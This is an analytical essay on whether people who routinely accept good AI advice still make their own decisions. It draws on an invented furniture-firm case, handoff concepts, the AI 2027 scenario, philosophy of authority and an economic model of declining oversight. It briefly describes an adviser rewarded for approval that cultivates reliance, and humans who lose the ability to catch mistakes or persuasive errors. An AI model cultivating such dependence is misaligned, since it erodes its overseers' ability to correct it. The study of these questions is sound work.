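# Routine deference to aligned AI advice, and whether the person still decides

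## Saying yes to an adviser that knows better

*The social consequences of AI delegation* (Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno, 2026) describes how a growing number of people ask AI systems about matters they once took to a doctor, a lawyer, a financial adviser or a friend. If the advice is good, a person may come to accept nearly all of it. It then becomes hard to say whether that person still makes the decisions or has in effect handed them to the system. This difficulty arises even when the system is honest, trying to help and usually right.

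In an invented case, the owner of a furniture firm uses an AI system for two years. It gives her 200 recommendations, such as to drop a supplier, raise a price, hire the second candidate, or borrow now instead of in the spring. She approves all 200, and they all turn out well. The firm has grown, the system never misled her, and she could have rejected any of the recommendations. The question is whether she or the system ran the firm.

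The owner chose the system, told it what she wanted from the business, signed every order and could have cancelled the subscription, so the natural answer is that she made the decisions. But her 200 signatures don't show whether she did. A clerk told to sign whatever arrived would have produced the same signatures and the same firm, and an owner who studied each question for a week and agreed every time would have the same record.

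The owner is the principal, meaning that the AI advises on her behalf and she has the right to decide. The AI system is the adviser, which makes recommendations and may also carry out the ones she approves. Deference is accepting a recommendation because of who gave it, without settling the question oneself. The owner defers if she drops the supplier because the adviser said to, but not if she goes through the late deliveries and reaches the same view. Rubber-stamping is approving recommendations so routinely that the approval step no longer affects what happens.

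People can defer to an adviser without rubber-stamping its advice, as patients defer to surgeons but can still refuse treatment. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends a similar policy for AI. A person accepts recommendations by default only where the system has demonstrated its reliability, and stays ready to overrule it if evidence shows that it is mistaken or working outside its domain. The furniture maker may have followed this policy for two years, but that depends on how she would have responded to a bad recommendation, and she never received one.

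Nobody knows how many people defer to AI more than is sensible. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno use the term "AI delegation" only for cases where someone builds an AI's recommendation into a consequential decision with little checking, little comparison with alternatives or little thought. They concede that existing studies do not show this to be widespread, since most measure intentions, willingness or self-reported use.

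The premise that the adviser knows better is easier to defend. Microsoft claims that its diagnostic AI is more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). In a *Science* study, an OpenAI model working from text records alone diagnosed real emergency patients better than two experienced physicians, though the researchers did not think this justified replacing doctors (KIOS, 2026, *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors*).

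### What an aligned adviser can still get wrong

The furniture maker's adviser is aligned in a narrow sense defined by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), he called an AI aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants it to do. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he gave this property the more specific name "intent alignment". The definition covers an assistant's motives but not its knowledge or ability, so an assistant that learns more becomes better at its job but no more aligned.

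In Christiano's own example, an assistant buys apples because it believes its principal likes them, but the principal prefers oranges. Christiano counts the assistant as aligned because it was trying to do what the principal wants. Philosophers would say that this description is true *de dicto* (of the aim as the assistant frames it) and false *de re* (of the particular thing it did).

An aligned adviser can misread an instruction, miss a side effect, or see the side effect and not realise that the person it advises minds it. Suppose the furniture adviser recommends a cheaper varnish without knowing that it gives off harmful fumes. It also recommends closing the workshop in the owner's home town, knowing that twelve of her neighbours work there but not how much she cares about them. A chemist could catch the mistake about the varnish, but only the owner can catch the one about the workshop.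 To catch it, she has to check the recommendation against her own wishes, which she won't do if she signs because the last 199 recommendations went well.

Christiano expects an aligned AI to ask the principal when asking is worthwhile, given how much the decision matters to her, how confident the AI is in its guess and how annoying she would find the question. He adds that the AI can also get this wrong and fail to ask when it should have. So even an adviser acting in good faith decides which questions reach the principal, and the better it believes it knows her, the fewer it will ask.

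*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) treats delegation as a choice made under uncertainty about how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how closely its values match the principal's, and its reach, meaning the kinds of problem it can access and solve. The conditions for being willing to delegate every decision are extremely demanding. Even when the values match, the principal must totally trust the agent's beliefs. Two hundred good recommendations about running a furniture firm give its owner good reason to trust the adviser on running the firm, but much less reason to trust it on whether to sell the firm and retire.

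### Handing over trust and handing over decisions

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now forecasts AI progress, distinguishes two ways of handing control to AI that people tend to conflate in *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026). Trust-handoff is putting AI systems in a position where they could ruin you if they chose to, and trusting them not to. Decision-handoff is letting AI systems make the decisions, either outright or in practice, as when a human is still "in the loop" but does whatever the AI recommends.

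His small examples come from programming. One example of trust-handoff is letting the AI model Claude write most of his code, knowing that it could probably insert security holes he would never notice. He also hands off decisions when he stops choosing file structures, states only the overall goal, and accepts each suggestion unless a two-second glance shows that it is insane.

Trust-handoff can happen without decision-handoff. If the furniture maker gave her adviser the passwords to the firm's bank accounts but still made every choice herself, she would be trusting it a great deal. Decision-handoff without trust-handoff is harder to arrange, because if she accepts every recommendation, a few bad ones could ruin her unless somebody else is watching the adviser closely. Kokotajlo therefore takes decision-handoff as a strong hint that trust-handoff has already happened.

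Trustworthiness does not settle whom to put in charge. Kokotajlo compares the choice to a nonprofit board hiring a chief executive. An honest candidate who obeys every order and leaves quietly when dismissed may still take the organisation somewhere the board never meant to go, because their values or attitude to risk differ from the board's. Once deception is set aside, the remaining problem is whether to hand over decisions.

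His large example comes from *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed fictional forecast by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues. In one of its two endings, an American company aligns its AI systems. An Oversight Committee of ten to twenty technology executives and government officials, including the President, has authority over them. The full committee must approve any change to the document that sets the AIs' goals and rules, and its formal orders outrank those of individual project leaders.

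In February 2028, one of the story's AI systems, Safer-3, lays out three strategies towards China: hold back, race, or make a deal. The President consults his advisers and the committee, then chooses to race. By June its successor, Safer-4, is advising American diplomats through earpieces at a summit, where the AIs on both sides steer the talks while the humans go through the formalities. In July Safer-4 negotiates a treaty with its Chinese counterpart and reports the whole discussion accurately to the White House, which approves the treaty. In five months the humans have gone from choosing among three strategies to approving one finished agreement.

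In *AI 2027*, both governments agree because the AIs make a compelling case that each side can verify the other's compliance, because the pace of progress makes people uneasy, and because the public wants a deal. Kokotajlo's later essay adds that the committee raised no objection because its members had stopped objecting, although they still had their veto. Every time they had objected in the past, Safer-4 had patiently explained why they were wrong and they had come to agree, so objecting had only caused delay.

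This is a story, and its authors call it a forecast, not a recommendation. Even within the story, the committee's record of losing arguments is a weaker reason to trust the adviser than its members suppose. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people, in which AI systems were reliably more persuasive than professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The advantage seemed to come from producing a lot of information quickly. After coaching, the human experts could tie with an AI limited to human speed and length. An aligned adviser with a sincere but mistaken view would presumably argue for it just as fluently. If the committee always ends up agreeing, its members may have started out wrong every time, or may sometimes have been out-talked, and they would have trouble telling which.

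The same committee also makes some decisions that are plainly its own. Its members support different candidates in the 2028 election and argue over who may use Safer-3 as a campaign adviser. They settle on equal access for both major parties, partly because someone might otherwise go to the press. Later, *AI 2027* leaves open whether the committee gives up its command of the AIs or uses it to end democracy. A committee that could do either has not lost control in every sense. It let Safer-4 decide about the treaty but made the election decision itself. This suggests asking about handoff separately for each kind of decision.

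Kokotajlo agrees that handoff comes in degrees. At one extreme, the AIs can decide anything and people are powerless to stop them. Towards the other, the AIs need approval from people who hold strong opinions and veto whatever looks bad. With enough human thought and opinion, it no longer counts as handoff. One reader of his essay objected that without a line between handoff and its absence, nobody can show a prediction of handoff to be wrong. Kokotajlo granted that the concepts would be better if they were easier to measure. Another reader described a president who makes all his own decisions from briefings that an AI wrote, and called this "epistemic handoff", close to decision-handoff in disguise. Cases like this make it hard to tell who decides by looking at who signs.

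Decision-handoff is not necessarily a mistake. Kokotajlo expects powerful people to hand over trust too early and decisions too late, keeping a human in the loop long after that human has begun to mostly slow things down. One reader replied that full decision-handoff goes well only if the AIs are wise, competent and really trying to do the right thing on questions where checking the answer is extremely hard, such as what a company's safety strategy should be. The furniture maker's 200 good outcomes are poor evidence that an AI meets these conditions, since she could see how each of them turned out.

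Real organisations have not reached the committee's position. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) looked at the firms where one would expect to find it first. AI agents write more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges, yet these companies have handed over decision-making less than any other part of AI research. People still set the broad direction and make the consequential go/no-go decisions. Human review is under more strain, because the volume and speed of AI output push reviewers towards either rubber-stamping it or passing the review to more AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues worry mainly about misaligned AI, but a reviewer with too much to read has the same problem when the work is good.

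### What routine approval leaves intact

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) offer a more exact way to describe what the furniture maker has kept. Their simplest case is one human delegating to one AI system, where an institution counts as one human if it is united enough. They argue that successful delegation depends on three human capabilities. *Comprehension* is the ability to understand how the system works and what it will do. *Instruction* is the ability to tell the system what to do. *Control* is the ability to keep or regain command of a situation when comprehension and instruction fail, for instance by shutting the system down.

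The owner still has control in this sense after 200 approvals. Critch and Krueger use the example of a power plug to distinguish control from instruction. Pulling the plug is a kind of message, but one that overrides every other message. The owner can still pull it. She has never had reason to, because this kind of control is for when things go wrong, and having it does little to show who decides while things go right.

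She still instructs the adviser in part, through her opening account of what she wanted. If that account was full and accurate, much of what happened in the firm may trace back to her. Her approvals add almost no further instruction. If an answer is yes with probability *p*, it carries −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*) bits of information on average. That is one bit when yes and no are equally likely, about 0.08 bits when yes comes 99 times in 100, and zero when yes is certain. A yes that the adviser can predict with certainty gives it no information about her wishes, so if they change, she will have to tell it some other way.

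Comprehension fares worst, because routine approval neither requires it nor gives her a chance to practise it. She can predict that recommendation 201 will be good but may have no idea what it will be, or why.

Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, disputes that being able to refuse advice is enough to keep a person in control. In Oberman's mathematical model, a fraction ε of a person's behaviour follows the advice, and the adviser's messages can raise ε over time. If the adviser can recommend any action the person could take, and the person's fallback is a course of action that does not depend on the messages, then a higher ε never increases the person's power and can reduce it. Oberman also studies an adviser that cultivates reliance because it is rewarded for approval. That adviser is not aligned in Christiano's sense, so this part of the work does not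 carry over directly to the furniture firm.

It also isn't safe to count on getting decisions back later. The essay *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that AIs might return power to humans, for example because they have finished what they set out to do, or because they cannot make themselves trustworthy at the next level of capability. In these cases the AIs choose to hand power back, whereas control in Critch and Krueger's sense requires that the human be able to take it back. The essay recommends keeping human decision-making institutions in place in the meantime.

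The furniture maker has what economists call formal authority, the recognised right to decide. It is uncertain how much real authority, or effective control over the decisions, she has.

Her signature is not enough to show whether she still decides, so this report begins with tests that use other evidence. It then covers the pressures on her: good reasons to stop checking, the effect of habit on attention and skill, a fading grasp of her options and her own aims, and competitors who do not stop to think. The remedies follow, some of which change how the AI gives advice while others reserve certain decisions for people. The report ends with how much of this the evidence supports.

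## What would show that the person still decides

Philosophers, forecasters and AI researchers have proposed several tests of who is in control. The furniture maker passes some and fails others because they measure different things: what she has a right to do, whose thinking explains what the firm does, whether her wishes make any difference, and whether she understands what she signs.

### The right to refuse

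The owner could have refused any of the 200 recommendations, and the adviser would have obeyed. People usually mean this when they say that a human is still in charge.

A veto can have an effect even if nobody uses it. A minister does not introduce a bill that she knows parliament will reject, and an adviser that predicts the owner will turn a plan down has no reason to propose it. The owner may therefore have approved every plan because the adviser had learned what she would refuse. This explanation only works if there were plans she would have refused. If she would have signed anything, the adviser had no refusals to anticipate, and her veto had no effect over the two years.

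Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that being "in the loop" is not enough for control. They were writing mainly about weapons that pick and attack targets by themselves. Many governments and campaigners wanted such weapons kept under "meaningful human control", but policymakers and designers had no detailed theory of what that meant. A person in the loop may influence only the less important parts of the process, lack the information or options to do anything useful, or be unable to respond properly under the circumstances. An operator who presses a button by reflex when a light goes on is in the loop but does not have meaningful control. The furniture maker is better placed than that operator, but she can still only accept or reject a finished plan, without seeing the alternatives the adviser discarded.

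### Whose mind to study

*Types of Handoff to AIs* gives a test of who decides that ignores formal rights. In its example, a child king trusts a grand vizier to manage his kingdom, though the king's word is still law. An outsider who wants to forecast whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour, ban a new religion or reform its taxes should study the vizier's mind and mostly ignore the king's. If that is the best way to forecast, the vizier makes the decisions in practice.

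The furniture maker seems to fail this test. She will agree with whatever the adviser concludes, so a supplier worried about losing her as a customer would learn more from the adviser's analysis of late deliveries than from anything she thinks.

The test can mislead, though, when the vizier is aligned. Suppose the kingdom stays at peace because the vizier knows the king hates war. A forecaster who studies the vizier will predict the peace correctly, but only because the vizier takes the king's hatred of war into account. Similarly, anyone who wants to predict the exact wording of a novel's French edition should study the translator, who chooses every word, but the author still decided who dies in the last chapter.

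A fairer version of the test would tell the forecaster everything about the vizier except his beliefs about what the king wants. If learning about the king then improves the forecast, the king's wishes may be having some effect. Even this can mislead, because the king and the vizier may want the same things by coincidence. The forecaster needs to know what would happen if the king changed his mind. If the king came to want war and the kingdom still stayed at peace, the vizier would be deciding.

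### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build their theory on this kind of "what if" question. They start from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, who hold that a person is responsible for an action when the process that produced it responds to reasons and is the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees a good reason to go out and help someone in the street, but can't, doesn't meet the first condition. Someone acting under brainwashing may respond to reasons, but through a process that is not her own.

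To make responsiveness precise, they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In their example, a television viewer leaves the Wimbledon final to get a coffee when Federer is about to beat Nadal. She comes back, sees Federer serving for the match and switches off, sure that he has won. But rain has stopped play, and the BBC is showing the previous year's final, which Federer also won. Play later resumes and Federer wins. Her belief is true and she has good grounds for it, but she would have believed it even if he had lost, so she doesn't know it.

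A system meets the *tracking* condition when its behaviour would change in the right way if the relevant human reasons, or the relevant facts, were different. Good results so far do not establish this. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without error, but did so by detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have classified a husky standing in snow as a wolf.

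The furniture adviser could have the same defect. Suppose it assumes she wants profit above all, and in all 200 cases the most profitable option was also the one she would have wanted. Its record would be perfect even though it was tracking profit instead of her wishes. The recommendation to close the workshop where her neighbours work is like the husky in the snow because it is the first case in which the two diverge.

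Tracking suits people who delegate because it doesn't require anyone to be present when a decision is made. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that control can work at a distance, although they doubt that existing military procedures are good enough for autonomous weapons. By the same reasoning, the owner could control two years of decisions through her opening account of what she wanted.

But the condition requires only that the reasons be human, so they may belong to designers, legislators or policymakers instead of the person using the system. A self-driving car should follow the traffic laws, and possibly not its driver's idiosyncratic reading of them. An adviser that refused to help the furniture maker underpay her staff might therefore be under human control but not under hers. The theory is also about moral reasons, so applying it to the price of a chair stretches it. Finding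 out whether *she* decides means considering only her own reasons, including those that are simply preferences.

Their other condition is *tracing*. At least one person who helps design or use the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, both what it can do and that other people may fairly hold them answerable for its effects. The idea comes from cases like the drunk driver, who can't control the car when he crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink. It also applies to a pilot who, as is normal in a split-second emergency, defers to the aircraft's collision-avoidance system. He is still responsible for having checked beforehand that the system would let him do his job.

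The same person needs both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its use is the commanders' business, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Neither group satisfies the condition. The same could easily happen in a furniture firm. The owner knows that twelve neighbours will blame her if the workshop closes, but she doesn't know the limits of the adviser's competence. The company that sells the adviser knows those limits better but doesn't expect to answer to the neighbours.

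A person can also accept responsibility for a decision without influencing it. Someone who knowingly settles an important question by tossing a coin understands what a coin does and has to accept the blame for the result, but what she wants has no effect on how the coin lands.

### Understanding the reasons

One might instead ask whether the owner can explain her decisions. She passes this test if she can point to the supplier's late deliveries and say how many fewer would have changed her mind, but fails if she can say only that she dropped the supplier because the adviser told her to. *Epistemic Deference to AI* describes a failing case in medicine, in which a doctor adopts an AI's diagnosis without knowing which features it weighed most heavily and stops thinking the case through herself.

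Being able to explain a decision is a poor test of whether a person made it. A good adviser supplies its reasons, so the person can repeat them without having decided anything, just as a chess fan with a good commentary can explain every move of a game he did not play. People also make real decisions about things they can't explain. A patient who couldn't describe an operation can still decide to have it, if she understands what it means for her in pain, risk and time off work. Understanding matters here mostly because it gives a person some chance of noticing when the advice is wrong, and how often people notice can be measured separately.

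### Ana and Ben

These tests can give very different results, as an invented example shows. Ana and Ben own similar firms and put the same 100 questions to similar advisers. Every recommendation is good, and both owners accept every one, so each has an agreement rate (the share of recommendations accepted) of 100%.

Ana has told her adviser a good deal about what she wants, and it bases its recommendations on that. If she had cared less about growth and more about her staff's working hours, 30 of the 100 recommendations would have been different. Ben's adviser assumes he has the values of a typical owner, which he happens to have. If his values had been different in the same way, he would have received the same 100 recommendations and approved them all. So value sensitivity, the share of decisions that would have been different if the person's values had been different, is 30% for Ana and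 zero for Ben, even though their approval records look the same.

Suppose we replace 20 of the 70 recommendations that did not depend on Ana's values with bad ones, each containing a plain mistake of fact, such as a delivery record that belongs to another supplier. Ana overturns one and signs the other 19. Her detection rate, the share of bad recommendations that she notices and overturns, is 5%. Her agreement rate has barely changed, and her value sensitivity is still 30%. Ben, a former auditor, gets the same 20 and catches 18.

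| | Agreement rate | Value sensitivity | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, all advice good | 100% | 30% | unknown |
| Ben, all advice good | 100% | 0% | unknown |
| Ana, 20 bad recommendations | 99% | 30% | 5% |
| Ben, 20 bad recommendations | 82% | 0% | 90% |

Anyone who tracked only how often each of them agreed with the AI would conclude that Ben was more independent. He is more independent about facts, but his firm would do the same things whatever he cared about.

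A little algebra shows why the agreement rate is such a poor guide. Let *b* be the share of recommendations that are bad, *d* the detection rate, and *f* the share of good recommendations that the person wrongly rejects. Then

agreement rate = 1 − *bd* − (1 − *b*)*f*.

Ana rejects no good advice, so *f* is zero and her agreement rate is 1 − 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.99, even though she misses nearly all of her adviser's mistakes. A person who catches every mistake of an adviser that is wrong 1% of the time has the same agreement rate, 1 − 0.01 × 1 = 0.99. When *b* is zero, as it was for the furniture maker, *d* drops out of the formula, so an agreement rate of 100% is compatible with any detection rate.

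The other two measures also need careful interpretation. A person can score 100% for detection by rejecting everything, so the detection rate means little without *f*. Value sensitivity depends on which alternative values one imagines, and a low figure is sometimes harmless, since almost any owner would want the leaking roof fixed. Ben's zero is worrying only because Ana's 30 show that some of these questions depended on what the owner wanted.

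Ana's 30% is also weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that her values affect what happens, but a ward's wishes also affect what a good guardian does, even though the guardian decides. The evidence would be weaker still if the adviser had shaped her values. The example and its three measures are invented for illustration, but they help locate the philosophical dispute. Defenders of deference mostly care about something like value sensitivity, while one of the strongest objections to deference is closer to a worry about detection.

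### The case that deferring keeps her in control

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz worked for decades on how one person could ever be justified in submitting to another's will. *The Problem of Authority* modifies his answer, the "service conception" of authority, and defends it against critics. Its core is the *normal justification thesis*. According to *The Service Conception*, this thesis holds that one person has authority over another when the second would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by trying to follow the first person's guidance. Raz also held that an authority should base its directives on those same reasons, and that a directive replaces the person's own judgement about what to do instead of being one more thing to weigh.

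On this view, the furniture maker loses nothing by deferring. She has reasons to keep good suppliers, pay her staff and stay solvent, and she acts on them better with the adviser than without it. Insisting on her own worse judgement would hardly give her more control over her aims. Deferring also doesn't require her to stop thinking. *The Service Conception* notes Raz's clarification that people may still rely on the reasons that favour doing what the authority says.

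Raz's account separates Ana from Ben. Both do better by following their advisers, so both satisfy the normal justification thesis. But Ben's adviser based its recommendations on a typical owner's reasons, which happened to fit Ben.

The philosopher Linda Zagzebski argued similarly about belief that when someone else is more likely to be right about a question, a person should adopt that view in place of her own reasons rather than average the two. *Epistemic Deference to AI* gives the "track-record" argument for this: when an authority reliably outperforms a person, mixing in her own evidence risks making her beliefs less accurate. For Zagzebski, a person who defers is still using her own judgement, because she has conscientiously concluded that the other is the better guide.

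*Epistemic Deference to AI* rejects the view that an AI's output should fully replace the user's own reasons, partly because opaque systems with good records encourage people to assume that the AI has already considered everything they know. It proposes that users treat the output as a strong reason to combine with their own. They should defer unless the question lies outside the domain where the system has proved reliable, there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, a comparably reliable authority disagrees, or they have independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

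These exceptions fit the furniture maker's case well. Whether to sell the firm and retire is outside the adviser's proven domain, and her attachment to the neighbours in the workshop is a reason it plausibly did not consider. But when no exception applies, she defers without weighing the advice against other reasons, so in an ordinary week she behaves exactly like someone who has replaced her judgement with the adviser's. The difference is whether she would notice an exception. The paper also concedes that few current AI systems will easily meet its standard for an authority. Narrow medical-imaging tools can come close, if they have passed rigorous clinical validation and give doctors a way to question odd results.

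Noticing is a problem for Raz's account too. In *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, Placani criticises Raz's further condition that people must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether an authority is legitimate. This condition is fairly easy to meet for advice on suppliers, because the owner sees the results, but much harder to meet where she will never find out what the alternative would have been like.

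*Against Deference to Authority* considers a less demanding account, in which people obey the law out of habit and do better that way than by deliberating. The habits worth having would vary widely from person to person. Habit probably explains how someone comes to sign 200 recommendations better than any theory of reasons that replace other reasons. However, the paper expresses doubt that an account based on habit would still count as a service conception. If the owner defers out of habit, it is also harder to say that she exercises her own judgement in doing so.

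The larger difficulty is that Raz and Zagzebski address when a person is right to defer, which is a different question from who decides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes authority in the normative sense from *de facto* authority, which a state has if it keeps order and people generally obey it because many of them think it has a right to rule. The vizier could satisfy all of Raz's conditions and still be the one running the kingdom. Similarly, the service conception can show that the furniture maker was right to follow the adviser without showing that she was the one deciding.

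A defender can reply that the adviser never commanded anything. Star and Delmas (2011) discuss a dispute between Raz and Stephen Darwall, who objects that the benefit of following someone's directions does not by itself give them a right to your obedience. Star and Delmas side with Raz on what they take to be Darwall's strongest criticism. Whoever is right, the owner wrongs nobody by ignoring a recommendation, which makes her freer than a citizen facing a law. But this freedom is again the right of refusal, and its value depends on how ready she is to use it.

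### The case that good advice is not enough

The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that a person is unfree if someone else could interfere in her choices at will, even if they never do. A slave with a kindly master may do as he likes all day, but only because the master allows it. On this view, a person does not control her choices if she can make them only as long as someone else's goodwill lasts, however reliable it has been.

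This objection applies to Ana even though the adviser serves her well. Her values affected 30 recommendations because the adviser kept consulting them. With a detection rate of 5%, she might not notice for a long time if the adviser stopped.

Defenders of deference can answer that Ana, unlike a slave, can dismiss her adviser, and Pettit does not object to a power that the person subject to it controls. But her right to dismiss it protects her only if she would know when to use it, so the detection rate matters even if every recommendation so far has been good.

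One reader of *Types of Handoff to AIs* raised an objection to the essay that also counts against Pettit. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, and its board and shareholders spend little time watching them. But the incentives against destroying it are so strong that it would be odd to say the shareholders had handed the staff their trust in any dramatic sense. The reader thought it more natural to ask how much oversight there is and how good the checks are. Similarly, if an outside accountant and a second AI system watched the furniture firm's adviser, the owner would depend much less on the adviser's goodwill, even if she never checked anything herself. That would partly answer Pettit, but it would not make her the one who decides, just as having an honest auditor does not make shareholders managers.

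Other critics object to the deference itself, even with safeguards. Gur (2024), in *The Razian Response to Philosophical Anarchism*, sets Raz against Robert Wolff, who claimed that authority is incompatible with moral autonomy. For Wolff, an autonomous person may do what somebody tells her, but only after judging for herself that she should. A patient fails this severe standard whenever she takes a prescribed drug on trust. A follower of Raz would say that people can use their own judgement to decide whose judgement to follow. Both sides could be right about the furniture maker, who judged for herself when she chose the adviser and perhaps never again.

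Deciding may also have value apart from its results. *Legitimacy Democracy and Razian Authority* argues that the normal justification thesis does not capture what makes a democratic authority legitimate. Citizens would still have reason to complain if a council of experts gave them better laws than their own votes did. Similarly, the owner may have started a furniture firm because she wanted to run one.

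Raz had already allowed for this with his *independence condition*, which limits authority to matters on which it is better to act well than to decide for oneself. Most people, for example, would rather choose their own spouse than have an expert choose a slightly better one. Since Raz never said that the owner should let someone else choose her life, and the critics can't plausibly say that she must choose her own varnish, they disagree only about where a business like hers falls in between. No general theory is likely to settle that for her.

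Moral questions are the hardest of these. Critics of moral deference say that a person who takes a moral conclusion on trust may be right without understanding why, and so can't justify herself or work out the next case. Defenders reply that someone who knows she is biased, as an owner might be about laying off people she has quarrelled with, does better to defer. They seem right on this point, since doing the right thing on advice is better than doing the wrong thing unaided. But if the workshop closes, the neighbours will want her to explain why, and saying that the adviser recommended it won't give them a reason.

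### Setting goals and changing them

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, complain that writers on losing control to AI often don't define control. They define it as the ability to choose realistic goals that are not "a foregone conclusion" and to reach them reliably. This definition has little to do with approving or refusing things. A person or an organisation sets the goals and uses a system to achieve them. The system must repeatedly sense what is happening, decide what to do and act. It must also be able to cope with whatever gets in the way, and its parts must not work against the overall goal.

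Under this definition, a person can hand over many decisions and still have control. A shepherd controls the flock without directing every sheep, and a delivery company controls whether its parcels arrive on time while its drivers decide how to drive. Chin and colleagues also cite the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci's "control paradox", in which people sometimes have to give up control at a lower level to keep it at a higher one, as when managers get better solutions from skilled staff by restricting them less. So far their argument supports Raz. The furniture maker may have gained control by deferring, since she now gets what she wants more reliably.

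The words "foregone conclusion" are meant to exclude goals like making the sun rise, which anyone can set and achieve without effort. They also seem to exclude Ben's goal. He wants his firm to grow, and it does, but it would have pursued growth whatever he wanted.

Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do. A heater that could warm the room in a blizzard is no use if someone has set it never to run at full power. Likewise, an owner's right to refuse is no use if she would never exercise it.

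Chin and colleagues disagree with the defenders of deference about changing goals. In their view, getting what you asked for is not enough if you can't ask for something else. A tourist who meets heavy traffic on the way to the airport and won't change his route may miss the flight and lose the holiday. AI can make such changes harder. For example, a company that has paid a great deal for a system built around one set of goals may be reluctant to revise them. They worry most about high-level strategic goals, because mistakes in these take a long time to discover and people who have used AI tools for years may come to defer too much on them.

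Tracking alone doesn't capture this. Suppose the owner fell into a coma and the adviser ran the firm faithfully according to the wishes she had recorded. Its recommendations would still track her reasons. But Chin and colleagues point out that a comatose patient can't set goals, and nobody would say that she was running the firm. An owner who is awake but never revisits what she wants is in a better position, because she could revisit it. How much better depends on whether she ever would, which was also the problem with the unused veto.

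The owner can try this test herself, unlike most of the others. Suppose she decides she would rather work three days a week than expand, and tells the adviser. If the next month's recommendations look much like the last month's, her goals were not steering the firm. If they change to fit, she is in control in Chin and colleagues' sense, at least of what the firm is for, even if she approves every one of them.

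## Why a rational principal stops checking good advice

The furniture maker who signed 200 recommendations without refusing one may have been careless, or may have judged that checking them wasn't worth the time. The better the advice, the less a check is likely to find, so an owner who weighs that benefit against the time a check takes will check less as her adviser improves. Economists worked this out for human subordinates long before AI advisers existed.

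*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) presents a theory of how formal authority differs from real authority. Shareholders have formal authority over a company but limited control over its board, and senior executives often rubber-stamp the projects their divisions propose. In the theory, a person can have formal authority without real authority because someone else is better informed. A boss can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but she won't want to if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

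### What a check is worth

Suppose the furniture maker needs a new timber supplier. There are several candidates, and they look identical to anyone who hasn't investigated them. At least one is so bad that choosing at random would be worse than doing nothing. Her choice of how hard to investigate depends on five quantities:

- *B* is what the best supplier is worth to her, say £10,000.
- *E* is the probability that she finds out for herself what every supplier is worth. She chooses *E* by deciding how much effort to make.
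- *g*(*E*) is the cost of that effort. It rises faster and faster as *E* approaches certainty.
- *e* is the probability that the adviser finds out what every supplier is worth.
- *α* is the share of *B* that she gets on average if the adviser's choice goes ahead. If its choices are worth £9,000 to her on average, *α* is 0.9.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, *α* is below 1 because the subordinate has interests of his own, such as perks or a project that would help his career. An aligned AI adviser has no such interests, but it can still misjudge what the principal wants, which also puts *α* below 1.

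If she is informed, she picks the best supplier and gets *B*. If she is not but the adviser is, she accepts its recommendation and gets *αB* on average. If neither is informed, she does nothing and gets zero. Her expected payoff is therefore

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB* − *g*(*E*).

Suppose she raises *E* by one percentage point. In that extra one case in a hundred she gets *B*, where she would otherwise have expected *eαB* from relying on the adviser. The gain is a hundredth of *B*(1 − *αe*), and the cost is a hundredth of *g*′(*E*), the slope of the cost curve. She should keep investigating until the two are equal:

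*g*′(*E*) = *B*(1 − *αe*).

The right-hand side shrinks as the adviser becomes better informed (higher *e*) or more aligned with her wishes (higher *α*). In both cases, she rationally checks less.

To see how fast this happens, take the cost curve *g*(*E*) = −*k*[ln(1 − *E*) + *E*], where *k* sets how expensive checking is, and suppose *B* is £10,000, four times *k*. A 50% chance of resolving the question then costs her about £480, a 90% chance about £3,500, and a 99% chance about £9,000. The curve's slope is *kE*/(1 − *E*), so the condition gives *E* = *m*/(1 + *m*), where *m* = (*B*/*k*)(1 − *αe*).

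The adviser has real authority when it is informed and she isn't, which happens with probability (1 − *E*)*e*.

| *α* and *e* | *B*/*k* | Her checking, *E* | Adviser's real authority | Her net payoff | Payoff if she never checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 4 | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.67*B* | 0.30*B* |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 4 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.86*B* | 0.81*B* |
| 0.99 and 0.99 | 4 | 0.07 | 0.92 | 0.98*B* | 0.98*B* |
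| 0.9 and 0.9 | 2 | 0.28 | 0.65 | 0.84*B* | 0.81*B* |

As the adviser improves from the first row to the third, its real authority rises from 13% to 92% and her net payoff rises by almost half. Being able to check is worth about £3,700 to her with the weakest adviser and about £8 with the best. In the last row, the adviser is the middling one but checking costs twice as much, perhaps because she has twice as many questions to deal with, so she checks 28% of the time instead of 43%.

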